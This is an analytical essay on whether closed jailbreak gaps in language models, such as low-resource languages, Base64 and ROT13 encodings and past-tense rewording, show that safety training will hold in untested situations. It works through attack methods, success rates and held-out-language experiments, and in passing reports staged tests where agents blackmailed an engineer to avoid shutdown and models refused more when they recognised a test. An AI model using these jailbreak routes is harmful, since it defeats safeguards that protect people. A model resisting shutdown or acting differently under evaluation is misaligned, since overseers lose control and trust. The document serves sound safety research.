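# What closed language and encoding gaps imply about AI safety in untested situations

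## Safety training, distribution shift and the two readings of a closed gap

During pretraining, a large language model learns to predict text from a very large and varied collection, and it picks up most of its abilities there, including many languages, data formats and simple codes. Developers then train it to follow instructions. In the same phase they give it safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests and keep to the rules they have written for it.

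Safety training has never worked equally well on all kinds of input. From 2023 on, researchers found that models which refused a harmful request in plain English would often comply when the same request came in another language, in a code or in the past tense. A gap is a kind of input on which a model behaves less safely than it does on the equivalent plain English. Later models have narrowed many of the known gaps and closed some, meaning that the failure rate on a stated test has fallen to about the plain English level. People will keep using models in situations that nobody has tested, and whether the closed gaps are evidence that models will behave safely there depends on how the repairs worked.

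### How safety training works

In the simplest form of safety training, developers collect harmful requests, pair each with a suitable refusal, and train the model on the pairs. Reinforcement learning usually follows. People compare answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which ones people prefer. They then adjust the main model so that its answers score higher. OpenAI set the pattern with InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The prompts came from hired labelers and early users, and over 96% of the data was English.

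The reinforcement stage raises the average of r(x, y), the reward for answer y to prompt x, over the training prompts. A prompt unlike any of these contributes nothing to that average, so the model's response to it depends on how training happened to generalize.

This procedure also never shows the model a rule. According to OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), models trained this way have to "reverse engineer" the ideal behavior from labeled examples. OpenAI instead teaches the rules directly. It gives a model the relevant part of its safety policy, records the model's reasoning and answer, deletes the policy text, and trains on what remains, so that the model learns to recall the policy without a reminder. It then applies reinforcement learning, using a reward model that has access to the policy.

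For GPT-5, OpenAI also changed what the training rewards. Refusal training had taught models to sort requests into safe and unsafe, and Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that this can be brittle. They gave o3, an earlier OpenAI model, two requests for the same technical details about pyrotechnics. It refused the one whose wording hinted at bad intent and answered the other in full. The newer method instead scores each answer for helpfulness (h) and safety (s), both between 0 and 1. The reward is h × s, so a plainly unsafe answer gets zero however helpful it is.

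Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution*, a long description of the character and values it wants them to have. In it, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that rules "often fail to anticipate every situation", whereas good judgment can adapt to new situations but is less predictable. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this claim in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained open Qwen models on documents about five rules, and then on documents that also either explained the values behind the rules or split the rules into many subrules. Both additions reduced misbehavior when the models acted as agents, so the results don't clearly favor judgment over rules. But explanations worked better than subrules against one fault, where a model reinterprets its own safety policy to justify harm. On Qwen2.5, the rate of this fault fell from 20% to 2% with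 explanations and to 12% with subrules.

Even so, a written policy is finite, and developers still teach its use through a finite number of examples, which can leave much open. Li and colleagues trained one copy of a small model on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, to a liking for affordable things, and another copy on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on identical chats expressing those preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The chats were consistent with both values, so they could not determine which one a model would learn.

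D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) described the general form of this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different models that score equally well on new data similar to the training data. In computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records, they trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The models performed similarly on familiar data but differently on unfamiliar data. These systems were far simpler than a current chatbot, but the argument depends on how much information the training data holds, so it should apply to chatbots too.

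### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of inputs or situations on which developers trained a model and the distribution it encounters in use. Practically every deployed model encounters some shift, so whether one exists matters less than how far a new input is from anything the developers had in mind.

An untested situation is sometimes only a new member of a known family, which is a set of related changes to an input, such as all languages or all ciphers. Developers who have trained a model to refuse in French and Chinese already know that language can matter, and the next language differs only in its details. But most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum,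 an industry body.

A new family is harder to prepare for. Developers who had thought only about languages, however carefully, would not have thought of requests in the past tense, because those are still in ordinary English.

A situation can be new because of what the model is doing, even when the wording is ordinary. Anthropic ran into this with Claude 4. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that nearly all of that model's safety data consisted of chat. This had been enough while people mostly chatted with models, but it was not enough for agents, which pursue a goal over many steps and use tools such as email. In staged tests, Claude 4 and other companies' models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) reports that refusal learned in text does not always carry over when a model controls a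 robot. Its samples were small, with one wording per task. The paper also notes that models may refuse more when they recognize a test (evaluation awareness), in which case refusal in real use would be rarer than measured.

An anticipated shift is one that developers named in advance and could train or test for. An unanticipated shift is one that no one had named when developers trained and tested the model. Whether a shift is anticipated therefore depends on when the model was trained and tested, as well as on the input. Once researchers had published the finding about tense, tense became an anticipated shift for every later model. The same is true of any gap that developers have deliberately closed, which makes such gaps awkward evidence about unanticipated shifts.

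### Mismatched generalization

Why should a model that understands a request in an unfamiliar form fail to refuse it? Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed an answer that most later work starts from. Pretraining covers a much larger and more varied body of text than safety training does. A model therefore has abilities that safety training never touched, and on inputs that call on those abilities it can follow the instruction while the habit of refusing stays behind. They named this mismatched generalization. (They also described a second failure, competing objectives, in which a request sets a model's training to be helpful against its training to be safe.)

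Wei and colleagues' clearest example is Base64, a standard way of writing data as plain characters. It is common in web text but was probably absent from safety training data. They took 32 harmful requests that OpenAI and Anthropic had used in their own testing. GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to 3% of them in plain form and to 34% when the exchange was in Base64. For Claude v1.3 the figures were 0% and 38%. The older and weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to only 3% in Base64 because it could not follow the encoding, and 91% of its replies were unclear.

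So a more capable model can have more gaps. Wei and colleagues concluded that scale alone would not fix the mismatch, since a model might not refuse harmful requests that rely on its new abilities. They called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. GPT-4 could rarely decode ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, but they suggested that a successor might. OpenAI's 2024 account of o1 includes a sample in which the model decodes a ROT13 request, works through the policy and refuses. This is a single transcript chosen by the developer, but it shows that a model can gain a new ability and the matching refusal at the same time.

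The hypothesis has held up reasonably well. Wei and colleagues had to infer the contents of the training data from behavior. Kutasov and colleagues, who had access to the data, considered whether some part of training had encouraged the blackmail, but attributed it mainly to gaps in what the safety data covered. They think that where safety data is sparse, a model falls back on what pretraining taught it to expect of an AI in such a story. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes the mismatch as a kind of overfitting, in which safety training fits the patterns in its limited data too closely. It therefore hypothesizes that attacks a model resists one at a time may succeed in combination.

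### Two readings of a closed gap

Suppose a model failed to refuse harmful requests in a dozen languages, and its successor refuses them. The developers may have made a general repair, which also works on kinds of input they didn't use to make it. For example, the new model may respond to the content of a request regardless of its form. Or they may have applied a local patch, which works only on inputs like those used to make it. In that case, the new model has learned to refuse in those twelve languages but is otherwise unchanged.

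The readings make different predictions, but not for every test.

| Test after the repair | If the repair is general | If the repair is a local patch |
|---|---|---|
| The same gap again (the same twelve languages) | Failure rate near plain English | Failure rate near plain English |
| A new member of the family (a thirteenth language) | Near plain English, or a little above | About as bad as before, except perhaps in closely related languages |
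| A new family (past tense, after work on languages only) | Better than before, by an amount that depends on how general the repair is | No better than before |
| A new kind of situation (an agent with tools) | Some improvement, though this is the least certain prediction | No improvement |

Retesting the same gap does little to distinguish the two readings. Evidence favors one hypothesis over another to the extent that it is more probable under the first. Both readings make a pass nearly certain, so a pass should barely change a reader's opinion. Such retests are still worth running, because a repair can stop working. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra mentions regression tests against jailbreaks (inputs crafted to get around safety training) from earlier rounds, as well as new rounds of automated attack, which can find problems the developers had not already repaired.

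Real models have shown both patterns. Claude v1.3 had apparently been trained against harmful role-play, and every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried on it failed, including some that worked on GPT-4. Other kinds of attack still worked, which looks like a local patch. Kutasov and colleagues describe something closer to a controlled comparison. They trained one version of Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios built to resemble the blackmail test, and another on a much smaller set of chats in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. Both did about equally well on the test, but the version trained on advice did better on a broader assessment of misbehavior, a difference no one could have seen from the blackmail test scores alone.

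The two readings are the ends of a range, and a model could fall between them. It could learn from training in thirty languages that language makes no difference to what it should refuse, yet learn nothing about tense. It would then refuse harmful requests in a thirty-first language but fail to refuse them when they were reworded in another tense, so the repair would be general only across languages.

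Even tests that are better than a retest can mislead. Outsiders seldom know what went into training, so a language they think is new to the model may have been in its training. The Frontier Model Forum says that developers rarely do safety training outside English. If that is true of the models whose language gaps have closed, patching one language after another cannot explain why they closed, but this is hard to check from outside. A model may also pass because it did not understand the request, as happened with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Base64, or because it refuses anything that looks odd. Claude v1.3 refused even a harmless request wrapped in role-play. Such over-refusal looks like safety in a test that has no harmless requests in the same unusual form. A single good score on unfamiliar data can also be luck. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) points out that if training could have produced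 many different models, one of them may do well on a given shift by accident.

### Accident and attack

An untested situation can be dangerous even without an attacker. Most of the known gaps came to light because someone was trying to make a model misbehave, but nobody attacked the agents that resorted to blackmail. A situation that differed from their training was enough. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) treats adversarial inputs as one of several kinds of distribution shift. Others include very long inputs and conversations of many turns, which come up in ordinary use.

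If L(x) is the harm that results from input x, the expected harm under an accidental shift is the average of L(x) over P′, the inputs that happen to turn up. An attacker instead searches for the maximum of L(x) over every input within reach, however rare that input is in ordinary use. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) similarly divides the error that remains after training into a part that comes from training data that covers natural inputs poorly and a part that comes from failing to find the worst case near a given input.

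A model's average failure rate across attacks can be much lower than its failure rate against someone who tries them all. If 28 attacks each worked on a tenth of harmful requests, independently of one another, at least one would work on about 95% of requests, since 1 − 0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.95. Real attacks overlap and vary in strength, but Wei and colleagues saw the same effect when they tested 28 methods on Claude v1.3. A dozen of the methods got nothing harmful out of the model, and the best single one worked on 84% of the 32 requests, but every request yielded to at least one method. A patient attacker can therefore jailbreak a model that still behaves well in most of the new situations it meets by chance. This makes a successful jailbreak weak evidence about average behavior, and good average behavior an equally weak guarantee against someone searching for failures.

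Which languages to test depends on whether the aim is to protect ordinary use or to prevent jailbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum suggests choosing which languages to evaluate in depth partly by number of speakers, which makes sense for ordinary use. For jailbreak testing it suggests broader coverage, because an attacker can pick any language, including one that hardly anybody uses with the model. People can also run into the same gap without trying to get around the model's safety training, simply by asking for something harmful in their first language.

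## What later models show about the known gaps

The language gap has the longest record. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated harmful English requests into low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. GPT-4's attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, rose from under 1% to 79%. In high-resource languages it stayed below 15%, according to the review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026).

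*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023) reports lower figures for people who simply ask in their own language. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to under 1% of the test requests in English and to an average of about 10% in nine other languages. An attacker who could try each request in every language, and needed only one to work, succeeded on 45% of requests with ChatGPT and 27% with GPT-4. Wei and colleagues' Base64 tests showed a similar early gap for encodings.

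### Languages since 2023

By 2024 the language gap had nearly closed for GPT-4o on at least one test. In *Multilingual Blending* (2024), the model answered none of the malicious questions in English, and its rate rose only to 5.8%, in Greek and Filipino. The older GPT-3.5 reached 15.8% in Irish. But GPT-4o answered up to 27% of the questions when they mixed several languages in one message. A tester who tried only one language at a time would have missed this larger gap.

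A model can also pass a safety test by misunderstanding the question, so *TukaBench* (2026), a test in African languages, counts deflections, where the model misses the point or changes the subject, separately from refusals. Switching from English to an African language mostly increased deflections and did not consistently increase harmful answers. GPT-5.2 gave fewer harmful answers than GPT-4o in every language, and fewer deflections. This is better evidence of progress than a lower failure rate alone, because the drop in harmful answers did not come from misunderstanding more requests. The benchmark also found more failures on requests written around local culture than on requests translated from English, so tests made of translations may overstate how far the gap has closed.

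*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compares the failure rates of eight open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) in English and eleven other languages, using translated requests from a test set called WildGuard.

| Model | English | Lowest of the eleven | Highest of the eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 27B | 0.3% | 0.0% (Estonian) | 0.9% (Amharic) |
| gpt-oss | 0.3% | 0.3% (Arabic, Czech) | 0.9% (Amharic) |
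| Gemma 31B | 1.6% | 2.2% (Estonian) | 6.8% (Chinese) |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.0% | 1.3% (Chinese) | 6.7% (Amharic) |
| Apertus 8B | 6.3% | 6.8% (Estonian) | 15.0% (Chinese) |
| Apertus 70B | 4.3% | 7.9% (Arabic) | 20.6% (Bulgarian) |
| Olmo 32B | 4.1% | 3.9% (Amharic) | 17.6% (Albanian) |
| Llama 70B | 11.9% | 0.8% (Estonian) | 12.2% (Chinese) |

For Qwen and gpt-oss, the gap has closed on this test. From a small Apertus model to its successor, the average over the eleven languages fell from 10.0% to 2.7%, while English fell from 6.3% to 2.0%. Chinese fell from 15.0% to 1.3%, but Amharic only from 7.8% to 6.7%. The Amharic figures are the least reliable in the table because some models often produce garbled text in that language, and the paper excludes that text from scoring.

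Unlike the other models, Llama fails far more often in English than in Estonian or Dutch. By the usual definition it has almost no language gap, but only because its English failure rate is so high. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) found something similar when it spread harmful requests over several turns of conversation. DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini gave harmful answers more than 70% of the time in English, Kiswahili and Afrikaans alike. A model can therefore show little or no gap with English and still be unsafe in every language.

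Smaller studies still find wide gaps in languages that the big test sets leave out. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), GPT-4o mini's attack success rate rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba, whereas Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly better in Yoruba than in English. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, found that the later Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English and only 35% to 55% in West African languages. These results don't establish that Gemini got worse, because Faruna used only 14 test requests and counted refusals, and a model that misunderstands a request doesn't refuse it either. Misunderstanding can also make a model look safer by lowering its attack success rate. Aya 101 looked 35 points safer in Yoruba than in English, which the Yoruba study attributes to how little Yoruba the model understood.

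*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a government test for the gap, led by Singapore's AI safety institute. The participants, who included counterparts from seven other governments and the EU, translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Native speakers checked the translations, and human annotators made the final decision on whether each answer was safe and relevant. On average, 85.1% of answers were acceptable for one model and 73.7% for the other, and results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of the English result.

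The weakest results came from jailbreak prompts, where only about half the answers in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili were acceptable for at least one of the models. On privacy the pattern reversed, and English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other. Most of these figures come from a single run, and both models were already old when the results appeared, so the figures are better evidence of how large the gap was a couple of years ago than of how large it is now.

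### Why two large studies disagree

Two studies appear to contradict each other. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, 2026) found that many models fail most often in English. Migone (*Global Security Blind Spots*, 2026) found that translation defeats safety training between a fifth and almost half of the time.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Migone |
|---|---|---|
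| Models | 61 configurations of closed models from five families | Ten widely deployed models |
| Languages | English and nine others | English and 78 low-resource languages |
| Measure | Failure rate in each language, over all requests | Failure rate in translation, over requests the model handled safely in English |
| Main result | 22 configurations failed most often in English | Mean rates from 21.9% to 44.4% |

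Zhang and colleagues used the 315 requests of MultiJail, the test set from the 2023 ChatGPT study. They ran the models at several randomness settings and asked every question ten times, producing 1.9 million responses. GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese, as the earlier work would predict. Another 22 configurations failed most in English, but this is probably not a broad trend, because 16 of them were Grok and four were DeepSeek. With four settings per model, those 20 are probably only five distinct models.

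The effect is large for Grok, which failed on 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali across all its configurations. Without reasoning, it failed on 35.4% and 18.8%. Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok had simply misunderstood the other languages and found this in only 2.2% of responses. When they repeated the comparison on a second test set, XSafety, 22 configurations again failed most in English (of 53 this time), but eight more were from the GPT family and eight fewer from Grok. The reversal therefore replicates, but which models show it depends partly on the questions.

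Part of the conflict comes from the measure. Let e be a model's failure rate in English, b the share of its safely handled English requests that fail in translation, and r the share of its English failures that become safe in translation. Migone reports b. Zhang and colleagues compare failure rates, and the difference between another language and English is

b(1 − e) − er.

Suppose a model fails on 20 of 100 requests in English and 20 in Swahili, with only four in common. The failure rates are equal, but in Swahili the model fails on 16 of the 80 requests it handled safely in English, so b is 20%. Because b can't be negative, Migone's measure can't show that a model is safer outside English. Random variation also raises b, since a model that answers inconsistently will switch from safe to unsafe on some requests even when they are repeated in the same language. Zhang and colleagues found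 that answers were less consistent in low-resource languages.

The measure can't be the whole explanation. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), which seems to be an earlier account of Migone's study, also compares plain failure rates and reports increases of up to 25 percentage points from English to low-resource languages. Welocalize (2026), which publicized the study, has a commercial interest because it sells multilingual content and data for training AI. Welo Data sorts the models into groups, from those that lose 20 to 25 points outside English to those that change by less than 6 points because they are unsafe in every language. An average over models therefore depends heavily on which ones a study includes.

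The choice of languages probably matters at least as much. The low-resource languages in Zhang and colleagues' study include Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, all with tens of millions of speakers. Many of Migone's 78 languages have far less text online. *TukaBench* found that Swahili, the best-resourced of its African languages, gave the most stable results. Welo Data reports that the odds of an unsafe answer were 60% to 90% higher in Nilo-Saharan and Niger-Congo languages than in low-resource Indo-European languages. If a model failed on 20% of requests in the Indo-European languages, it would fail on about 29% to 32% in the other two groups. Zhang's and Migone's studies could both be right if the gap is small in the languages that developers and testers usually cover and still wide in the rest.

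Poor translation makes the remaining gaps harder to measure. Welo Data used commercial machine translation and checked samples of it. Migone reports that the order in which language families fail is confounded with how often the translation itself breaks down, though differences between models in that order remain under every control. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers rate 945 translated requests in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and 11% had noticeable problems or worse. In one, a question about starting a car without its key had become a question about warming up a car, and answering that is not a safety failure. Bad translations produced some of the extreme cases, but translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how much harder particular requests were to handle safely in another language.

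Most studies have another language model grade the answers, because hardly anyone can read hundreds of thousands of them in dozens of languages. Vij and colleagues found that one such judge disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. A common mistake by the judge was to pass answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. If a judge makes this mistake more often in one language than in another, it can create a false safety gap between them or hide a real one.

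Zhang and colleagues' judge did better, agreeing with humans on 93.2% to 96.6% of a sample of 300 answers. But the remaining 3% to 7% is at least as large as DeepSeek's total failure rate of about 3%. The sample was balanced across languages and three model families, so the error rate in the full data may differ. Even so, DeepSeek's reversal could easily be noise, unlike Grok's. Rankings are even more fragile, since nine of the ten models changed places when Migone calculated the same quantity in three ways from the same answers.

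The 2023 figure of 79% came from a different test, so using it as the baseline could exaggerate progress. MultiJail offers a closer comparison. ChatGPT failed on about 10% of its non-English requests in 2023, while the GPT models that Zhang and colleagues tested failed on 4.2% to 6.6% across all ten languages. The judges differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the failure rate when someone simply asks in another language has roughly halved. In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum still warned that safety training can degrade outside English, especially in low-resource languages and in prompts that mix languages.

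### Ciphers and known jailbreaks

There is less evidence on ciphers and other encodings. Wei and colleagues' Base64 figures date from 2023, and by 2024 some researchers thought refusal training carried over to certain encodings. Other encodings evidently still bypassed it. In August 2026, Townsend (2026) reported in *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* that researchers had got past both models' safeguards with encrypted requests.

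Developers do not always fix even the gaps they could have known about. *Security Stress Test* (2026), by the research group FAR.AI, reports that a public jailbreak written for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's predecessor worked on the new model without changes.

The newest closed models are much harder to jailbreak, at least with the attacks that testers have collected. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. These tests mix single-turn and multi-turn attacks, so they measure resistance to jailbreaks in general, and the success rate for cipher attacks alone could be lower or higher.

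### The past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) found that a much simpler change, rewording a harmful request as a question about the past, got many models to give harmful answers. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, they had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword 100 harmful requests from a public test set in this way. They made up to 20 attempts per request and counted it as a failure if any attempt got a harmful answer. With GPT-4 as the judge, GPT-4o failed on 1% of the direct requests and 88% of the reworded ones.

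A single attempt succeeded on 57% of requests. If each attempt had a 57% chance of success on every request, 20 attempts would have succeeded on practically all of them, so some requests must have been much more resistant than others. Success was close to total on hacking, fraud and economic harm, and lower on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests in the last three categories contain telltale words. If so, the models were refusing partly because of those words, which a change of tense can leave intact in one request and soften in another.

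Other models had the same gap, though its size varied. Rewording requests in the past tense raised the attack success rate from 0% to 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0% to 27% for Llama-3 8B, which had an extra instruction to be safe. Rewording in the future tense was less effective, with rates of 61% for GPT-4o and 5% for Claude. The rates also varied considerably with the choice of judge. When Llama-3 70B graded the answers, the past-tense rates were 65% for GPT-4o and 25% for Claude, but the gap remained with every judge.

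The study also compares the past-tense attack with an older one, which adds a string of characters found by automated search to the end of a request. Strings already found on another model worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% to GPT-4o. Rephrasing requests in the past tense worked on 47% and 65%, as scored by the same judge. Andriushchenko and Flammarion take this as a sign that developers patch known attacks and remain exposed to new ones. The strings were fixed in advance, so a new search against GPT-4o might have done better than 1%, and OpenAI may never have trained against these particular strings. But whatever made them fail on GPT-4o did not protect it from past-tense requests.

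A model called R2D2 provides slightly more direct evidence because its training is public. Its developers trained it against this kind of automated search. It failed on 23% of direct requests, which is already poor, and on 98% of requests phrased in the past tense.

Reasoning didn't solve the problem either. OpenAI had trained o1-mini and o1-preview to reason about its safety policy before answering, yet rephrasing requests in the past tense still worked 84% of the time on o1-mini and 78% on o1-preview. In the successful attacks, the model often acknowledged that the request might be harmful, according to the summary of its reasoning, but answered anyway because the question was about history. Many of the answers were less useful to an attacker, such as general advice on writing an article when the original request was for the article itself. Under the stricter Llama judge, the success rate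 was 50% for both models. Within a few months of these results, OpenAI gave an example of o1 decoding a ROT13 request and refusing it, so a model could recognize a harmful request in cipher and still miss one in ordinary English.

Closing the gap on purpose was easy. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, training it further on a small set of examples. They paired 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests with refusals and mixed these with ordinary conversations in various proportions. They then tested the result on the other 50 requests and measured over-refusal on 100 borderline but harmless questions about the same topics.

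| Refusals in the training mix | Past-tense attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The repair carried over to the 50 test requests, which the model had never seen. But the same model had reworded them in the same way as the training requests, so this is generalization within the past tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not report whether the repaired models also did better with the future tense, other languages or any other kind of rewording, which would show whether the repair was general. The repair also made the model refuse many harmless questions, more than a fifth of them at the lowest proportion that brought the attack's success rate to zero. The researchers think more data would improve this trade-off.

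Andriushchenko and Flammarion hypothesize that refusals learned in English carry over to languages such as French because a model represents the same idea similarly in different languages. Refusals would not carry over to the past tense because the model has to represent past and present differently to tell them apart. They did not test this hypothesis. It fits the good results in widely used languages better than the poor ones in low-resource languages, where the model may never have formed the shared representation.

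The past-tense measurements end with the o1 models of 2024, so they don't show whether current models still have the gap. Developers have known how to close it since then. If a 2026 model refuses past-tense requests, that may mean only that its developers applied the known fix.

### How gaps enter the record and leave it

A high proportion of closed gaps on a list of known weaknesses shows that developers respond well to findings, but it doesn't show how many gaps nobody has found. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, such a list would have included low-resource languages and encodings, and the model would have looked much better than GPT-4 on at least the first. The list would not have included harmful requests written in the past tense, although that rewording worked on 88% of requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out that an earlier attack, which led up to a harmful question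 over several turns, sometimes ended with a question in the past tense, and they showed that this last step was often enough by itself.

Most current tests have the same limit. The safety index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) checks whether refusals hold under "common adversarial techniques", which are by definition already known. It avoids one older problem by also scoring whether models answer harmless requests, so a model can't do well by refusing everything.

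A gap that has closed for typed requests can also remain open for web pages the model retrieves. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested models that fetch web pages before answering. Closed models refused 49.1% of harmful requests when the page was in the original English and 43.2% when it was translated. Refusals by small open models fell from 21.6% to 14.1%, though mid-sized ones showed no drop. The user's request was always in English, so a test that translated only the requests would have missed this effect.

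Outsiders rarely learn why a gap closed. Suppose a model that used to answer harmful requests in Bengali now refuses them. Its developers may have added Bengali examples to its safety training, or the model may have learned Bengali well enough for its English refusals to apply. Or the model may be unchanged, and a separate filter may now block the requests. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes two recent filter models that cover 17 and 119 languages, and notes that their training relies substantially on machine translations of English safety data. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services and open models without any filters, so filters may affect the closed models' scores.

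A filter trained on 119 languages may not work at all in a 120th, and it may share the weaknesses of the model it protects. The filter in front of o1 blocked 78% of harmful requests in the present tense but only 27% in the past tense. The fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo is an exception to this uncertainty, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion chose the training examples themselves and published their method. To tell whether a fix is general or only covers the cases in its training data, researchers need to control that data and test the model on something it left out.

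## Experiments that leave languages and encodings out of training

If researchers train a model to refuse harmful requests in Korean and then test it in Vietnamese, which they left out of the training, any improvement has to come from generalization. Retesting the model in Korean could not show whether the training generalizes to other languages.

Interpreting such a held-out test requires the failure rates before and after training, in both the trained and the unseen languages, and a measure of over-refusal.

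Researchers outside the big AI companies can run these experiments only on models they can train themselves, so much of the public evidence comes from open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. They also control only the training they add, so a language they leave out may still have been in the developer's safety data, and it was very probably in the pretraining data.

### Sixteen unseen languages

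The broadest of these experiments appears in *How I Aligned Your Model* (October 2026). Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag wanted safety data in dozens of languages, but models with good safety training tend to refuse even to translate a harmful request. The researchers therefore removed the harmful words from each request, leaving a harmless template with labeled blanks. They had a model translate the template, then filled the blanks in the new language with either harmful or innocent content. The innocent versions share nearly all their wording with the harmful ones, so a model can't learn to refuse a request because of that shared wording.

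The training part of the resulting dataset, MSafeTemp, covers 44 languages and was built from 2,000 English requests. For testing, the researchers put 200 different requests through the same process in 60 languages. Every test request was therefore new to the models, and 16 of the test languages were not in the training data.

The researchers fine-tuned each model on refusals, answers to the harmless requests and ordinary instruction data. In a second stage, they sampled pairs of answers from each model and trained it to prefer the better one. The table shows average rates outside English, before and after both stages.

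| Model | Attack success, 43 trained languages | Attack success, 16 unseen languages | Over-refusal, all languages but English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% | 10.3% → 6.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% | 2.7% → 19.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% | 4.5% → 5.3% |

The unseen languages ended at most 1.2 points above the trained ones. A local patch would have left them between 11% and 16%.

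For Apertus, a difference of 1.2 points still means failing twice as often, but most of that difference comes from two African languages. Its failure rate fell only from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu and from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa, while the other 14 unseen languages averaged 1.4%. For Llama and Olmo, the average failure rate in Zulu and Hausa fell by roughly three quarters.

Olmo's gap is only half a point partly because of Amharic, one of the trained languages. Its failure rate in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, which raised the trained average. Without Amharic, the gap would be a full point. The original Olmo may have looked safe in Amharic only because it could hardly write the language.

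The over-refusal rates show that the models did not all learn the same thing. In Bosnian, which was not in the training, Apertus's attack success rate fell from 10.1% to 0.9% and its refusals of harmless requests fell from 9.7% to 6.8%, so it had become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Olmo's attack success rate in Bosnian fell from 31.0% to 1.5%, but its refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.8% to 28.3%, so part of what carried over was a greater tendency to refuse. Safety experts who checked a sample of the "harmless" requests agreed with only 65% of the labels, so the true over-refusal rates are probably lower. Mislabeling can't explain Olmo's increase, though, because the requests were the same before and after training.

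The training also cost the models some ability. Llama's score on a test of grade-school math fell from 84.0% to 68.5%.

### Could the unseen languages have been easy?

Bosnian is an easy test in another way, because it is nearly the same language as Croatian and Serbian, which were both included in training. Galician is similarly close to Portuguese, and Belarusian to Russian and Ukrainian. A repair could work in these languages without being very general.

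Basque has no known relatives, and nothing in the training was closely related to Georgian, Armenian, Irish or Welsh. Apertus's failure rates in these five languages still fell from 9–14% to 1.1–1.8%, much like the other unseen languages. Llama also ended below 2.5% in all five. Zulu was the worst of the unseen languages for both models, even though it belongs to the same family as Swahili, which was in the training. Relatedness to the training languages therefore explains little of the result.

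A more promising explanation is how well the models already knew each language. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had guessed that refusals carry over between languages when a model represents the same idea similarly in both. That would fit the results if the models had read enough Basque to do this but not enough Zulu. The study did not test this explanation. Apertus did much better in other African languages when they were included in the training. Its failure rate in Yoruba, for example, fell from 26.7% to 1.2%. This suggests that some Zulu examples would have fixed most of the problem in Zulu.

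A model's original safety training may also do little for a language like Yoruba. According to *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and Qwen2.5 7B with 74.9%. On the MSafeTemp test, the same Llama model's initial failure rate was only 20.4%, so measured failure rates in such a language depend heavily on the test and the judge.

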